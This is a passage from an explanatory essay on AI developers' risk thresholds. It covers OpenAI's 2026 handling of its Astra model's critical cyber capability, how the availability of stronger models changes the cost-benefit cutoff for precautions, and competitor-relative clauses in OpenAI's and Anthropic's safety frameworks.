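On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached its Critical level of cyber capability, and it slowed work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the precautions by more than three weeks. One correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are correct, so developers should also record the ones that prove false.

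### When stronger models are available

Protecting an old model prevents less harm once attackers can easily use a stronger one. Suppose protecting Model X would prevent harm worth 10C if no alternative existed, but attackers could cause three-quarters of that harm with another model. The precaution would then prevent harm worth only 2.5C, and the cutoff would rise from 10% to 40%, so a 21% chance would no longer justify the precaution. This applies only if the same attackers can use the stronger model for harm, so a stronger model with effective safeguards has little effect on the cutoff.

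The same reasoning can shorten the forecast period for published weights. If attackers will have a much stronger, unprotected model within a year, the 12-month chance of 21% matters more than the 24-month chance of 33%. The developer then has to forecast when that model will appear, and should not assume an early date just because it is convenient.

Two companies with equally dangerous models could also use each other's models as an excuse. Each can argue that protecting its own would achieve nothing while the other's remains available, even though protecting both would prevent the harm. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risk relative to competitors.

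OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed. A stricter rule would allow comparisons only with models whose weights are already public, because another company can still restrict a model that it hosts.
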